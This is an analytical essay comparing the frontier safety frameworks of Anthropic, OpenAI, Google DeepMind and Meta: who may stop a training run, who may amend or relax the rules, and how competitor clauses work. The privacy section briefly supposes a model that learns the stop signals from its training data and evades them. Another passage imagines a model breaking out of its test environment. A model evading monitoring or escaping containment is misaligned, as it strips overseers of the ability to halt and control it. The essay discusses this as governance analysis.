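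Under a similar provision, Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company decides whether that description fits, and the provision does not give governments any power to stop the run.

### Authority and the ability to end the job

Stopping the run requires technical access as well as authority. A training run is a set of programs running on many machines at once, and a person with the right permissions on the computing cluster can end them. Engineers can usually resume from the last saved checkpoint, so a mistaken stop should only delay the run and leave hardware idle.

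The authority to stop a training run and the technical ability to do it may belong to different people. A chief executive might have full authority but no login for the cluster. A night-shift engineer might be able to end the job within minutes but have no permission, and might reasonably worry about being fired for it. In the hypothetical case, the head of evaluations may have neither the authority nor the ability.

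None of the four texts states who can stop a training run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind come closest in their descriptions of security. For models at the High threshold, OpenAI requires staff on call around the clock to respond to security incidents. Google DeepMind gives round-the-clock incident response as an example of a Security Level 2+ measure. Neither company says that these teams can stop training, or that they would respond to a test result as well as to an intrusion. Outside its framework, OpenAI has written that its monitoring alerts go to people who can stop workloads, but it has not specified what positions those people hold.

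Stronger security could make a run harder to stop. For a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, Google DeepMind recommends a security level that may include measures to "prevent unilateral access". Anthropic recommends that the whole industry eventually restrict what even chief executives can do with models that automate research. OpenAI wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. These are sensible precautions against theft and sabotage, but if ending a job needs the same approvals as copying the weights, stopping a run overnight could require waking several people to approve it.

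A company can avoid this by letting one person end a job without also letting them read, copy or change the model. Restarting the job could still require two people. None of the texts describes such an arrangement. A drill would quickly show whether the person with authority to stop a run can reach someone with access, but none of the companies promises to hold one in its current framework.

### A stop-work rule at US nuclear laboratories

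Other industries have rules for stopping dangerous work. One is *Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), Part 851 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers contractors at sites controlled by the Department of Energy, including its national laboratories.

Under this rule, workers have the right to stop work "without reprisal" when they discover that employees are exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards". A worker can also decline a task if they reasonably believe that it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury and that there is no time to use the normal reporting channels.

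Workers must use the right "in a justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the procedures in their employer's safety programme. The employer must write those procedures, tell workers about their rights and put up a poster where they can see it. The employer must also submit the programme to the department for approval, and cannot carry out work without an approved one. If the department does not respond within 90 days, the programme counts as approved.

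The Secretary of Energy can also order a contractor to stop work, and the order takes effect immediately unless it gives another date. The contractor has 15 days to ask the Secretary to withdraw or change the order, but the request does not suspend it. Contractors covered by the government's nuclear liability scheme can be fined up to $121,876 for each violation of the rule, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

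| Element of the Code of Federal Regulations rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any worker may stop dangerous work | No | No | No | No |
| A stated danger that justifies stopping | Only in certain competitive situations | Yes, the Critical threshold | Implied | Implied by the critical rating |
| Protection from reprisal | For reporting breaches | Not stated | Not stated | For reporting breaches, under a procedure still in development |
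| Someone outside management can order a stop | Not stated | The board | Not stated | Not stated |
| A regulator approves the procedures | No | No | No | No |

The largest gap is in the first row. Anthropic and Meta both promise to protect staff who report breaches, and Meta also plans to protect those who refuse to act unlawfully. But reporting a problem does not stop the work, and continuing the hypothetical run might break neither the law nor the company's framework. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives some staff a power closer to the one at the laboratories, but only after a security alert.

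OpenAI and Meta do better than the section on workers' rights at specifying when stopped work can resume. Both publish conditions that must hold before development of their most dangerous models continues, though neither names the person who decides. The section on workers' rights leaves the matter to each employer's procedures.

The analogy also has a serious weakness. The laboratory rule protects workers from hazards they can often see, such as a chemical leak or an exposed electrical cable. The main danger in the hypothetical run is to people outside the company, and the evidence for it is an uncertain test result. The danger may not be imminent either, since no outsider can use the model yet. Even if the rule applied word for word to AI companies, the head of evaluations might not meet its conditions. The case for stopping tonight would be stronger if the model seemed to be breaking out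 of its test environment or someone were trying to steal it.

A training run is easier to stop safely than much industrial work, because a saved checkpoint stays as it is, while halting a chemical process halfway can create a new hazard. This makes it more reasonable to let more people stop a run, provided that restarting it requires a more careful decision.

The laboratory rule is under revision. In January 2026, the Department of Energy proposed in *Worker Safety and Health Requirements To Support Reform of Nuclear Reactor Testing* (2026) to drop individual approval of safety programmes for contractors under its Office of Nuclear Energy, partly to speed up new reactors. An internal paper from the Department of Energy (2026) recommended applying the changes to those contractors early, through an exemption. The department's explanation of the proposal mentions no change to workers' right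 to stop work, but the government would have less opportunity to check in advance that the procedures supporting that right at these contractors were sound.

### Could the real rules be private?

AI companies could reply that they have detailed rules for stopping a run but have good reasons not to publish them. It is plausible that they have such rules, because OpenAI paused several kinds of work in the summer of 2026, which would have been difficult if nobody knew whom to ask.

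Some details should stay private. Attackers could use a list of the people who can end a training job to choose whom to deceive or threaten. An intruder who knew the exact procedure could impersonate an executive and sabotage a run. If a company published the precise signals that trigger a stop, thieves could try to avoid them, as could a model that had learned about them from its training data. Names and telephone numbers would also go out of date quickly.

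An attacker gains very little from learning the basic structure, such as that the head of safety may pause a run, that the pause lasts until two executives agree to lift it, or that the board must hear about it within a day. Some companies already publish comparable facts about launches. Meta, for example, identifies the executives who decide on deployment. Naming the office that can stop training seems no more dangerous.

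Under the laboratory rule, a public regulation sets out the right to stop work, its conditions and the government's powers, while each employer's programme contains the detailed procedures. Workers can ask for a copy of the programme, and the department reviews it. An AI company could similarly publish one paragraph on who may stop and restart a run, and show the full procedure only to its staff and an outside reviewer.

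The practical argument is a little stronger, since a short rule might not fit every kind of run, and a company might worry that critics would accuse it of breaking its word whenever staff improvised in an emergency. But a rule can leave room for improvisation if it only sets a minimum, such as a list of roles that can always order a pause, and doesn't prevent anyone else from ordering one.

Keeping the whole rule private also means that existing checks may not cover it. For example, Anthropic's yearly outside review covers only the commitments in its policy, so the reviewer has no reason to check an unpublished rule for pausing training.

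## Who can change or relax the rules

When a safety rule blocks a launch or a training run, a company can satisfy the rule, hold back the work or rewrite the rule. Rewriting may be the easiest option, so the power to amend a framework affects the authority to approve launches and halt training. An officer's veto is much weaker if a colleague can delete the condition the officer is enforcing.

In May 2025, Anthropic made a training pause less likely by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic said the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard in time to release Claude Opus 4 later that month.

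### Who approves an amendment

| Framework | Who proposes a change | Who decides | What the company promises to publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | The new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Not stated | The chief executive or a designee, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Not stated |
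| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The SAG, executive leadership or any of several officers | Not stated; two boards or their committees see material changes | Material changes and the reasons for them, within 30 days |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Not stated | Not stated; unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Not stated |
| Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework | The director of alignment and risk is responsible for updates | The director and the chief AI officer | The new text, with a justification |

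Anthropic has the strongest rule, because the two executives who approve Risk Reports cannot change the policy without a board vote. The trust must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, but the board only has to consult it about amendments to the policy. The directors could therefore remove the approval requirement over the trust's objections, and the trust probably could not replace them before the change took effect.

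Anthropic also doesn't promise advance notice of changes. It can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so most outsiders may not learn about a dropped rule until it no longer applies.

OpenAI's chief executive can change the rules that limit his own decisions. The SAG reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then goes through OpenAI's standard decision-making process. Since leadership can make decisions without the SAG, it could presumably amend the framework without waiting for the recommendation. The board could reverse the amendment, but nobody has to tell the directors about it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but doesn't promise to publish the results, so the public may not learn about a review that changes nothing.

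OpenAI has stricter rules for changing its other document, the Frontier Governance Framework. It must present material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland. This is not the same as seeking approval, and OpenAI could present a change after making it. OpenAI must also explain the change publicly. However, the Frontier Governance Framework has no halt rule, and OpenAI does not promise to give an explanation if it deletes the halt rule from the Preparedness Framework.

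Google reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. The "appropriate" bodies then review the new version and the assessment behind it. Google does not say whether they can reject a change. It has published all four versions, though it has not promised to do so. Version 3.1 includes a list of changes, but the list gives only a date for version 3.0, which dropped the passage on putting development on hold.

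At Meta, the two executives who assign a model's risk rating also confirm any change to what that rating requires. One of them supervises the other, and the board has no stated role. Meta promises to publish a justification for each modification in its change log, but the log for version 2 gives no reason for changing the measure for critical-risk models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

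None of the frameworks sets a waiting period for amendments or exempts models already in training from them. After the hypothetical biological weapons result, OpenAI's chief executive or Meta's two executives could in principle loosen the relevant condition the same evening, while the run continued. At Anthropic, this would require a board vote. A company could prevent changes like this during a run by applying a looser rule only to training runs that begin after it publishes the change.

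### Relaxing a rule without an amendment

A company can also relax some of its safeguards without changing its framework. Anthropic describes its current safeguards in its Risk Reports and promises either to follow that description or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. It should try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The policy does not require a board vote for such changes, and a safeguard could lapse for several months before the public heard about it.

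Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals introduced in version 3.0 of the policy, is even easier to change. The goals are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic does not specify who may revise them. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it failed to reach them. It must discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports, so the main penalty for giving up on a goal is damage to its reputation.

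OpenAI may not need to amend its framework to end a halt, and it apparently did not do so when it set new security requirements for Astra in August 2026. Its 30-minute stop rule is also outside the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI therefore has a financial reason to scale the monitoring back, and it has published no rule on who would have to agree.

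Google DeepMind only recommends a security level for each threshold, and Google may adjust these levels as its understanding of the risk changes. Meta gives several of its numerical limits only as examples. It can revise its 50% limit on harmful actions in misalignment tests, for instance, as its testing methods improve. There are good reasons for this flexibility, since tests go out of date. But staff could also adjust a limit because a model was about to exceed it, and a public explanation at the time of the change would make it easier to tell which reason applied.

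### Anthropic's three competitor scenarios

A competitor clause lets a company's safeguards or delays depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic lists its clauses in Appendix A. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence Anthropic needs | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
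| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it has done so |
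| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The delays cover development as well as deployment, so they are the closest thing to a halt rule in the current policy. However, one careless competitor can prevent both of the first two scenarios from applying. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and not all of its competitors have strong safety measures, so it has no duty to delay, even if the other rival is very careful. Anthropic might still choose to delay, and it says the commitments do not prevent this.

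Uncertainty has the same effect, because Anthropic must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals. It admits that it will often lack enough information to know whether a scenario applies, which could easily happen because companies keep their most advanced internal models secret. By contrast, under its 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects staff to stop an activity unless they can show that the alert was false.

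Anthropic writes that "we" will use "our best judgment" in uncertain cases. The chief executive, the RSO or both would probably decide whether a scenario applied, given their other powers under the policy. Nobody outside Anthropic has to confirm their view of its rivals.

Anthropic has reversed how its competitor clause works. Williams and Freund explain that the company used to start from a high level of safeguards, which it might lower if its rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and adds stronger safeguards if its rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. Someone therefore has to make a case for tightening the rules, rather than for relaxing them as before. In version 2, Anthropic also promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause.

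### OpenAI's three conditions

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, so a rumour about a rival's plans should not be enough. It may then adjust its requirements for that type of risk only if it:

1. finds that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
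2. publicly acknowledges the adjustment
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

The public acknowledgement is valuable because employees, journalists and regulators could challenge the decision. The other two conditions are weaker than they appear. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly reduce its own and still be more protective. OpenAI could also more easily argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers could already use the rival's model. If several companies applied the same clause, the least careful developer would set the standard, and the others would stay slightly above it.

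OpenAI does not say who confirms the facts about the rival. Under its ordinary procedure, the SAG would advise and the chief executive or a designee would decide. It is also unclear how the clause affects the halt rule. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust "safeguards" and does not mention halts, but a lower standard for Critical models would be easier to specify, which would shorten a halt.

Rivals can also influence an ordinary launch decision. When the SAG judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' deployments of models that have crossed the same threshold. The three conditions don't apply to this step, so OpenAI could give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing an adjustment, although it does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

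### Rivals in Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks

Google DeepMind treats marginal risk as one factor among several. When staff assess the residual risk of misuse, they may consider whether another company's publicly available model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. If so, releasing Google's model is less likely to increase the danger. The unnamed governance function decides whether to accept this argument when it considers approving an external deployment. It doesn't have to acknowledge publicly that a rival's model affected the decision, or keep Google's safeguards stronger than the rival's.

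The comparison can affect training too, because Google may accept the security of a model's weights if it matches that of similar models. Weak security across the industry could therefore help justify continuing a training run. Google also thinks strong security has limited social value unless the whole field adopts it. This is partly true, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's.

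Meta's framework appears to have no explicit competitor clause, and nothing in it allows Meta to relax a safeguard because a rival has done so. Meta does compare each new model with a "reference class" that includes other companies' models, and it uses test results and incidents from models in that class to anticipate problems and assess residual risk. Several of its cyberattack scenarios also measure a model's effect against a world without frontier AI, so a rival's release can't make Meta's model look harmless.

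Under Meta's 2025 framework, whether a model was covered or counted as critical depended partly on rivals' models. The framework applied only to models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so a dangerous model that only equalled a rival's could fall outside it. To count as critical, a model also had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and if two companies' models could both enable it, arguably neither did so uniquely. In version 2, Meta widened the definition of frontier AI and made "substantially contribute" its main test. The new version is stricter on this point, though it no longer includes the promise to stop.

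### Firm commitments or discretion?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment started a debate about how far a company should bind itself in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, has defended the change at length. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, set out the reasoning behind it and a detailed case against it.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Another argument is that a mandatory pause discourages honest assessment, because it gives the company a strong incentive to conclude that a model has not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky also considers the highest security standards currently unachievable, so a promise to pause until they were in place might have meant a very long pause.

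The argument about incentives is good, but it applies to any rule with burdensome consequences, including the marginal-risk exception in the current policy. A halt rule also does not always prevent a candid assessment. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 even though its framework required a halt after that finding. However, OpenAI had by then introduced new safeguards and was judging for itself whether they were good enough, which made the finding much less burdensome.

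Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have broken a well-known promise and attracted public scrutiny, and perhaps regulatory action. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would provoke the same reaction if it acknowledged in a Risk Report that the risk was unacceptably high but still argued for deploying the model.

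The best reply is that the old promise was never as firm as it seemed, because it had an escape clause and the board could amend it, as it eventually did. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They compare three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the escape clause, or dropping it openly and adding other measures. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its model added little risk.

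This reply shows that the commitment was weak, but it still had some value. Although the board could rewrite the promise, Anthropic had to either keep it or abandon it in public, and it lost some people's trust by abandoning it. Without the promise, Anthropic can decide not to pause without outsiders knowing that it considered pausing. Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly make up for this, since Anthropic must publish its reasons for continuing and acknowledge significant absolute risks. But Anthropic writes the reports, sets the goals and makes most of the redactions itself.

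Williams and Freund concluded that the new policy was better than they had first thought, particularly because it increased transparency about internal models. They also warned that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency. Six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite took effect, Meta dropped its promise to stop developing critical-risk models. The timing fits the warning, but Meta did not cite Anthropic, and it added preparedness reports and other disclosures in the same version. The trend did not begin with Anthropic's rewrite, since Google DeepMind had removed its passage on holds five months earlier.

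Later events give some support to discretion. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model in late 2026, although no published rule clearly required it. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer also went beyond what its halt rule required. These decisions show that companies will sometimes slow down voluntarily, but are weak evidence about what a company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

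Some commitments would avoid most of the problems on both sides. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, or promise minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. An approval rule would not force Anthropic to pause while its rivals continued, so the argument about falling behind hardly applies. Anthropic could extend this rule to training by specifying who must agree before a run continues after a dangerous test result.
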